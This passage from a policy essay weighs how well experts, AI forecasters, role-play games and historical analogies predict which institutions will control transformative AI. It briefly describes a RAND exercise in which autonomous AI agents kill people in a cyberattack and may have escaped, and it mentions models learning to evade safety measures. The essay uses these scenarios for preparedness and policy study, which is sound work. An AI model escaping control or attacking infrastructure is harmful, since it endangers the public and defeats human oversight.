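Two methods did better. One is a more disciplined way of using the historical comparisons that people make anyway. As Green, in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as she can.
2. She rates how similar each one is to the present case.
3. She matches the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the present one.
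4. An administrator, not the expert, derives a forecast from her answers.

Someone forecasting the nurses' strike might list a teachers' strike that ended in compromise and an ambulance drivers' strike that the drivers won. If she rated the teachers' strike as more similar, the administrator could record a forecast of compromise, even if she expected the nurses to win. Having the administrator derive the forecast from her ratings prevents her from ignoring the evidence she listed in favor of her first impression.

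*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) found that experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Those who thought of two or more analogous cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Letting experts work together did not improve their accuracy.

The other method was role-play. Students took the parts of the people in the dispute and negotiated, and their decision became the forecast. Kesten Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that this method was 62% accurate. Game theorists, who specialise in analysing strategic choices, were right about a third of the time.

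| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 29% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Game theorists | about 33% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Students in role-play | 62% |

Role-play seems to work because the players interact. Green and Armstrong also asked people to think themselves into each role without acting it out, and Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports that this did not improve accuracy. This is probably because a person imagining both sides of a dispute cannot surprise herself the way an opponent can.

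These are large improvements, but they come from only eight conflicts. If a method's forecasts for one conflict went from all wrong to all right, its average would rise by 12.5 points, almost the whole difference between unaided experts and structured analogies. The 60% figure is even weaker evidence because experts chose which of the conflicts sent to them to forecast, and those who could recall several close cases may have had easier conflicts or been better forecasters to begin with.

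Every participant also received a list of the parties and the possible outcomes, whereas for AI, finding out who the parties are is much of the problem. Most writers who compare AI with the atomic bomb or the internet have not followed the four steps. Vermeer's comparison of four technologies, for example, was not meant to forecast who would decide.

### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments that followed

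The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He had collected about 82,000 forecasts by the time he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

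On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones. Well-known experts tended to do worse than obscure ones, perhaps because journalists prefer confident stories.

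Tetlock also studied how experts reacted when their predictions were wrong. Many argued that the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Green and Armstrong cite this work as one reason experts may fail to learn even from good feedback. Forecasters whose AI scenarios run late can reasonably argue that slower technical progress explains the delay, but this is also one of the excuses Tetlock heard most often.

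A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held between 2011 and 2015. Its members, mostly volunteers, answered questions about world politics and updated their answers as news came in. Tetlock's team called the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in groups, and most of them kept doing well the next year. A short training course in probability also improved accuracy.

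Tournaments often grade people by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, her score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Confident mistakes add a lot to the score, so people do better if they know how unsure they should be.

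The tournament showed that forecasting politics is a skill, which Tetlock's earlier results had left in doubt. But most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and in his earlier study experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

### AI forecasters

By July 2026, AI systems could probably forecast about as well as the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

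Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In mid-2025 the AI team was 20 points per question behind. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 points behind in the summer 2026 contest, a gap far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

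A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind when an AI system was leading the Metaculus Cup in August, with four other AI systems in the top ten.

Some of this success may come from copying. For some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price by August 2026, so an entrant that mostly repeated it would score well. A question such as which official would take charge of an escaped AI may have no useful price to copy, because few people have thought about it and fewer have bet on it.

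The questions are also narrow. In early 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. An AI that does well on these questions would probably help estimate whether a court will rule against the government by a certain date, but its record doesn't show that it can predict which institutions will be powerful in 2032.

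### Games about an AI race

Role-play did best in Green's tests, and several groups now use games to explore what might happen with advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, representing two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to divide its AI research and picks two policy actions, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. A game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

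*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of governments. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues stress that international cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe in the games.

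This evidence is what the three senior facilitators remembered in interviews, not a count of outcomes. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the designers have a reason to make races dangerous. The usual four teams are governments and companies, so courts, legislatures and investors can become important only if a player or the facilitator brings them in.

### RAND's emergency exercises

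RAND simulates emergencies instead of a long race. In each session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior officials on a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a game in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

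The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to analyse the AI or to shut down infected machines, and they turned to private companies for both tasks.

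*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of an exercise in which an American company claims to have built artificial general intelligence and asks for government support, shortly after news that China is spending $200 billion to build it within a year. Players struggled to judge whether such claims were true. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise whose proposals also concern information, including early warning of biological threats and better intelligence.

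In RAND's games, the executive branch makes the decisions, and companies matter because officials depend on them for facts and technical help. The executive branch's role follows from the design, since every player acts as an adviser to the president. The officials' dependence on companies is more informative because the players discovered it themselves. It is also consistent with the Hugging Face breach, which the public learned about from OpenAI.

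### Why a game is not a forecast

Green's role-players acted out a dispute that already existed between known parties, and he could check their decisions against the real ones. In an AI game, the designers invent the crisis, choose who takes part and decide what the technology can do, so Green's results may not justify treating these games as forecasts. The 43 games also share the same four teams and the same assumptions, so they are not 43 independent pieces of evidence.

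Two sessions of another AI tabletop exercise show how much these assumptions matter. In one, the designers made the American government unusually competent and frightened of AI, and it led an international pause that let the humans win easily. In the other, they gave these qualities to China, which had less leverage over the leading companies, and the AIs won easily.

RAND's format also leaves out some of the interaction that probably made Green's method accurate. The players argue with one another, but they are all on the American side, and China's moves come from a script. When they discuss how Beijing would respond, this is close to the role-thinking that did not help in Green and Armstrong's tests. Intelligence Rising is better in this respect because real opponents play China and the companies.

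Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they seem well suited to it. If officials repeatedly cannot tell who caused a simulated attack, someone should work on that problem before a real attack happens, even if the simulated one was unlikely.

### Which results carry over to an unprecedented event

Of these tests, the pandemic index most resembles predicting who would handle transformative AI well, because experts assembled it in advance for an event much larger than any they had recently seen. People could rank AI agencies in a similar way by their technical staff, budgets and legal powers. The ranking might be somewhat informative on average, but it would deserve little weight in choosing a single agency to rely on.

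Confident and experienced experts, who have a poor record in other areas, will probably predict poorly about transformative AI too. Experts on AI policy get even less feedback than labour negotiators, since nobody has been through an intelligence explosion and learned from the result. A famous forecaster's certainty that the government will or won't take control should therefore count for little without the reasons behind it.

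Structured analogies are harder to apply to transformative AI because the most accurate experts had direct experience of a close case, which nobody has here. Some experts might have such experience for a smaller part of the problem, though. For example, a former export control official knows how her department treated earlier technologies, and a lawyer who has worked on emergency injunctions knows how judges behave when the government cites national security.

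Role-play would be most useful once a dispute had taken shape. In January 2026, for example, a few groups of students could have spent an afternoon playing Anthropic, the Pentagon and the White House. A list of outcomes supplied by the organisers would probably have left out the supply chain laws. Players would have had a better chance of finding those laws if they could invent their own moves and had a government lawyer to tell them which powers existed.

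A more basic limitation of tournaments is that organisers cannot score forecasts about whether an institution will matter, because nobody observes what would have happened without the institution. They can only ask about visible events, such as whether the Commerce Department will restrict another model before July. People could learn from good answers which institutions are likely to act, but they would still have to judge whether the action made a difference.

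## What the cases share, where they differ, and why prediction is hard

The table compares eleven decisions about the bomb, the internet, encryption and AI. The "expected" body is the one that held formal authority, or that an informed person at the time would probably have named.

| Decision | Expected to decide | Decided | Power used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the bomb | Briggs's uranium committee | Vannevar Bush's office, then the Army | The president's backing and wartime money | 26 months |
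| Who would control the bomb at home | The Army | Congress, which set up a civilian commission | A new law | 12 months |
| The internet's technical rules | Governments and the telephone standards body | Engineers and companies | Open standards | About two decades |
| Encryption exports | The NSA and the licensing departments | Software companies, helped by Congress and the courts | The argument that they were losing sales | Almost 7 years |
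| Who would run OpenAI in 2023 | The board | Employees and Microsoft | A threat to leave | 5 days |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Its leaders and investors | Two state attorneys general | Charity law | About 10 months |
| Military use of Claude | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and the president, partly checked by a court | Supply chain laws | Hours for the president's order, 27 days for the injunction |
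| Release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | Export controls | 1 day |
| European rules for AI | The European Commission | The Commission, with rules on models that Parliament strengthened | A new law | Over 5 years |
| H200 chip sales to China | The US Commerce Department | The Chinese government | Withholding approval for imports | About 10 months |
| The US–China incident channel | Diplomats and security officials | Finance and trade officials | Existing trade talks | 4 months |

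In nine of the eleven rows, someone other than the expected body decided. The exceptions are the Pentagon and the European Commission, and even they acted in ways few people foresaw.

Nine out of eleven probably overstates how often predictions fail, because people tend to write about cases that surprised them. They rarely write about an export licence that the Commerce Department grants as the exporter expected. Some of the expectations are also reconstructions, such as the entry for the incident channel, which is a guess about what an observer would have said in 2024.

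### Patterns and their exceptions

In most cases, people used powers they already had. Only domestic control of the bomb and the European rules required a new law. The export order of June 2026 extended an existing power the furthest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to access to them.

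Encryption is the main exception. Officials applied an old law on munitions to new software and enforced it for years, but eventually gave way.

The executive branch tends to act first, as it did with the Clipper chip, the supply chain designations and the export order. But acting first doesn't always decide the outcome. The Clipper chip failed, and Beijing blocked most of the H200 sales after Washington approved them. In the OpenAI restructuring, however, a company acted first and state officials responded.

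OpenAI's directors, the NSA and Briggs all had formal authority but lost to people without it. The attorneys general and the Commerce Secretary also had formal authority, and companies complied with them. One possible explanation is that formal authority holds when the people subject to it cannot avoid it. OpenAI's employees could go to Microsoft, and foreign customers could buy foreign encryption. But Anthropic could not quickly move its business out of American jurisdiction, and OpenAI could not take a charity's assets beyond the reach of state law.

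This explanation doesn't fit Briggs, who lost control because the president gave Bush more power. It was also devised after the outcomes were known, so the same cases cannot be used to test it.

### The argument from historical analogy

People who expect a government or a company to take charge of AI because one took charge of an earlier technology rely on an argument like this:

1. The earlier technology resembles AI in relevant ways.
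2. A certain institution mattered for the earlier technology because of those ways.
3. Therefore, a similar institution will matter for AI.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought other planets might have living things because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

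The philosopher Mary Hesse called such similarities between two cases horizontal relations, and the causal connections within one case vertical relations. Reid had many horizontal relations but no good evidence that moons or rotation cause life. Many comparisons between AI and the bomb have the same weakness. Both technologies are powerful and have military uses, but those features help predict who will be in charge of AI only if they were the reason the Army took over the bomb.

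Scientists can often test an analogy, but nobody can run such a test on an intelligence explosion beforehand. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this.

#### Which similarities are relevant

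Someone in 1939 might have expected the Army to take charge of the atomic bomb because it would be a weapon. The Army did take over in 1942, but mainly because the project needed secrecy and very large factories. The forecast would have named the right institution for the wrong reason, and anyone who applied the same reasoning to AI would draw the wrong lesson.

Drawing an analogy also means assuming that the differences are unimportant. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* makes this point about people who compare the war in Ukraine to the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. They have to assume, for example, that Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons makes no difference. This assumption can be defended, but people can say "this is Munich again" without defending it.

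John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for facts about the earlier case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. For AI, some of the most important facts are of this kind. For example, we don't know whether frontier models will keep needing a scarce physical ingredient.

#### Whether the institution mattered for that reason

Outcomes can depend on luck. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, was chairman of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He happened to be an expert on the Great Depression and used that knowledge to decide what to do. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* calls this "sheer good luck". Someone who concluded from 2008 that central banks are good at handling unprecedented crises would be crediting the institution for something partly due to its chairman.

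Historians can ask what would have happened without him, and the Belfer Center argues that any claim about causes requires asking this kind of question. But the answers are uncertain, especially when one accident leads to another.

#### Which analogy to choose

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than the internet still disagree about which part of nuclear history to use. Hatz found proposals modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory that several governments jointly fund. Inspectors would be important under an agency, one country's security officials under a new Manhattan Project, and scientists under a shared laboratory.

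Early studies often looked at the 1940s, when scientists first tried to control the bomb, while more recent ones often look at later treaties and safety rules. Hatz warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

#### How many cases there are

If the eleven decisions in the table were independent and randomly chosen, nine surprises would be consistent with a true surprise rate anywhere from 48% to 98%. The real uncertainty is greater because seven of the decisions concern AI since 2021, several involve the same few companies and the same American administration, and none happened during an intelligence explosion.

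### What analogies can still do

A single past case can show that something is possible, though it is little evidence of how likely it is to happen again. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, officially proposed giving it up to an international authority, so a leading power can make such an offer. The encryption dispute shows that a government can give up control of a technology its security agencies want to restrict.

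Analogies can also reveal mechanisms if people examine them carefully. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed a method for this in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains that decision-makers should first write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They then list the likenesses and differences between the situation and any proposed analogy. May's rule was that anyone who cannot think of at least three of each should consult a historian.

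Here is a short version for the encryption dispute and the control of AI models that companies keep on their own computers.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Security agencies fear what foreigners could do with the technology | Users could copy an encryption program and keep it, but a company can switch off a model it hosts |
| The US government has used export controls | One programmer could write a good encryption program, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model |
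| Foreign suppliers offer alternatives | Foreign encryption could plausibly replace American products, but the best Chinese models are still some months behind |

Anthropic cut off a hosted model in June, so we know that a company can do this. It is unclear how long Chinese models will remain behind American ones. Companies that oppose export controls assume that foreign customers would switch to Chinese models if they lost access to American models.

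Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Here, it would help to know whether large European companies looked for Chinese suppliers after the June order. If they did, American companies could again argue that controls only help foreign competitors, and that argument would get stronger as the Chinese models improved. The analogy is therefore a reason to watch the gap between the two countries' models, though it cannot show who will win.

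Donato's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him not to order the strike. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped both as less useful.

This is weak evidence for the method, because Kennedy's team worked 24 years before the book came out and Donato picked a crisis that ended well. The lists also don't show how much weight each item deserves. One of the Belfer Center manifesto's writers compared the United States and China with the European powers of 1914 and found seven likenesses and seven differences. He concluded that war was unlikely, but more likely than he had expected. Another historian could accept all fourteen points and disagree with his conclusion. Green's experiments are better evidence that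 listing analogies can help, though the improvement came partly from having someone else turn the lists into a forecast.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Companies and governments read forecasts about themselves and react, so a forecast can change what it predicts. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the export order on Anthropic's models, shows how this could happen. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI had planned an open launch, and the administration approved a broad release in July.

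Suppose, using invented figures, that an export order would have cost OpenAI $400 million and waiting would have cost it $40 million. Waiting would be the cheaper choice if OpenAI thought refusing to wait carried more than a 10% chance of an order. A forecaster who publicly put that chance at 30% could have persuaded the company to wait. No order would then have come, and the forecast would have looked too high even if 30% was the correct chance of an order had OpenAI refused.

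Forecasts can also help bring about the outcomes they describe, because officials who find a prediction attractive may propose it as policy. After Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build general AI, a commission that advises Congress recommended one, though it may have had other reasons.

This makes an institution's influence hard to see. The Commerce Department affected the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order, so a list of its official actions against OpenAI would omit the episode.

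### Crises that open a brief chance for change

Social scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a shock that turns small differences between institutions into large and lasting ones. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, take an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce and raised their wages. Serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe, where lords used their power to hold wages down, while feudalism weakened in Western Europe, where they did not.

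An observer before the plague might have noticed that Eastern lords were slightly more powerful than Western lords, but would have had little reason to think the difference would still matter centuries later. The same could be true of a small difference today, such as whether a country's AI institute is allowed to see models before their release.

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries diverge more than most shocks do, partly because governments disagree about what AI is. In 2020, few governments disputed that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. Today, some governments see AI mainly as a way to industrialise, others worry about cyberattacks, and others about jobs. Nagar and Eaves also think countries would diverge less if AI improved slowly and spread widely, because governments would have time to learn from one another.

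A crisis can also open a policy window, a short period in which lawmakers accept changes they would normally reject. According to Watney, the United States created most of its modern biosecurity system soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The next window for AI might follow a large cyberattack, a child safety scandal, proof that a company's AI had misbehaved internally, or a sudden Chinese advance. Each would probably give power to different people. A cyberattack would strengthen the security agencies, for example, while a child safety scandal might strengthen state officials and the courts. A forecaster would therefore have to predict both the crisis and the response.

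People usually identify critical junctures afterwards, when they know which shocks had lasting effects. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was the kind of event that could have created an opportunity for policy change, but Congress had not passed a law in response by early December.

### Work that AI may take over

In every case in the table, the people in charge needed others to carry out their decisions. If AI does the work of staff, officials and soldiers, those workers lose the leverage that OpenAI's employees had in 2023, and these cases become less useful as evidence.

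If an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that all 100 go along with it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to 77%. Real people influence one another, and one refusal may not stop the order, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people involved matters.

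AI could also provide new checks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that legislatures could forbid officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. Watney is interested in cryptographic methods that would let congressional committees and inspectors check how the government's AI had reasoned without revealing confidential details. Either idea could replace some of the leverage people lose, but only if lawmakers adopted it before officials came to rely on systems without such checks.

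### Building general capacity

One response to all this uncertainty is to improve governments' ability to deal with whatever happens. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call their version radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to prepare to regulate competently later. Their argument has four assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
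- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage the risks.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses.
- Building the capacity to do this takes years.

Their proposals mostly concern information and staff. Companies would report safety test results to the government. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have emailed their results every few months. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without being punished, even if nobody had broken a law. California's law gives its special protection only to staff whose job includes handling catastrophic risks. Governments would also hire more technical experts than they need now, and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

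Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has federal rules to replace them. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress might not pass those rules for years.

"Radical" refers to the money. They argue that a measure would be worth paying for even with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the stakes are so high. This is a good argument for spending more overall, but it applies to too many measures to help much in choosing between them.

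Watney has similar aims but proposes more institutions, including a board to investigate accidents and an observatory that would spend heavily on computing to find out how dangerous current models could be. Some of these bodies could start outside government and join it later. In other cases, two or three organisations could compete, pursuing the same goal in different ways.

Watney favors flexibility because expert opinion changes quickly. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted their own research included in models' training data so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave it out because models could learn from it how to get around safety measures. A law based on the earlier view would have required developers to include it.

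The June export order gives some support to the case for capacity. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issues export licences, told lawmakers that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, he said that such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the center's staff did the evaluation, they helped bring about an order that stopped a release, even though the center has no power to stop one itself. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

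### The danger that governments abuse new capacity

The same order also illustrates the main objection. Lawfare describes a view that the order was an overreaction at best and, at worst, part of a vindictive campaign against Anthropic. Other public models reportedly had similar abilities, and the government had no plans to restrict them. A better-staffed testing centre would have made the order better informed, but it could also have made singling out one company easier to justify.

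The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration on this, imagines a president giving the newest models to his own party before an election and withholding them from the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but argues that outsiders would not know if it had, because the rules are secret.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of abuse. But they note that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to do exactly what it did or threatened to do in that dispute. They argue that information, staff and testing are much harder to misuse than emergency powers, and that Congress and the White House should oversee the agencies.

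White House oversight doesn't help if the White House is the source of the abuse. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A reader who commented on a shorter version of Bullock's (2026) argument thought this ruling would make it harder to build up an independent expert staff.

Some forms of capacity are safer than others. Protecting whistleblowers helps Congress, courts and journalists as well as the executive, and it helps expose officials who abuse their power. Reports that only one agency can read strengthen that agency. Someone worried about abuse could therefore support much of Winter and Bullock's list but insist that more than one institution receive the information.

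### Preparing specific plans

The other response is to write a plan in advance for what a particular body should do. For example, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict an AI model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it.

Such a plan can save months in a crisis, because officials don't have to first argue about who has authority. It can also limit the power it creates, which extra staff and money do not. If the June order had required public reasons and a court hearing within days, Anthropic could have challenged it before losing 18 days of sales.

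The plan may address the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete when people started using personal computers. California's vetoed AI bill of 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, although this gives more power to unelected officials.

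A plan can also prepare the wrong institution. Someone could have spent 2025 preparing Congress to supervise model releases, but the Commerce Department ended up doing it by letter. And if lawmakers create a power for emergencies, an official can use it when there is no emergency.

The two approaches are compatible, and Watney supports both. He wants capable institutions, and he wants experts to have proposals ready for the next policy window, down to the legal wording. Otherwise, he expects lawmakers to panic or adopt rules the industry has written. A draft is fairly easy to adapt, so a procedure for pausing a dangerous model could go to Congress, the Commerce Department or a state legislature, depending on which was willing to act. People who have spent years getting to know one agency are much harder to redirect.
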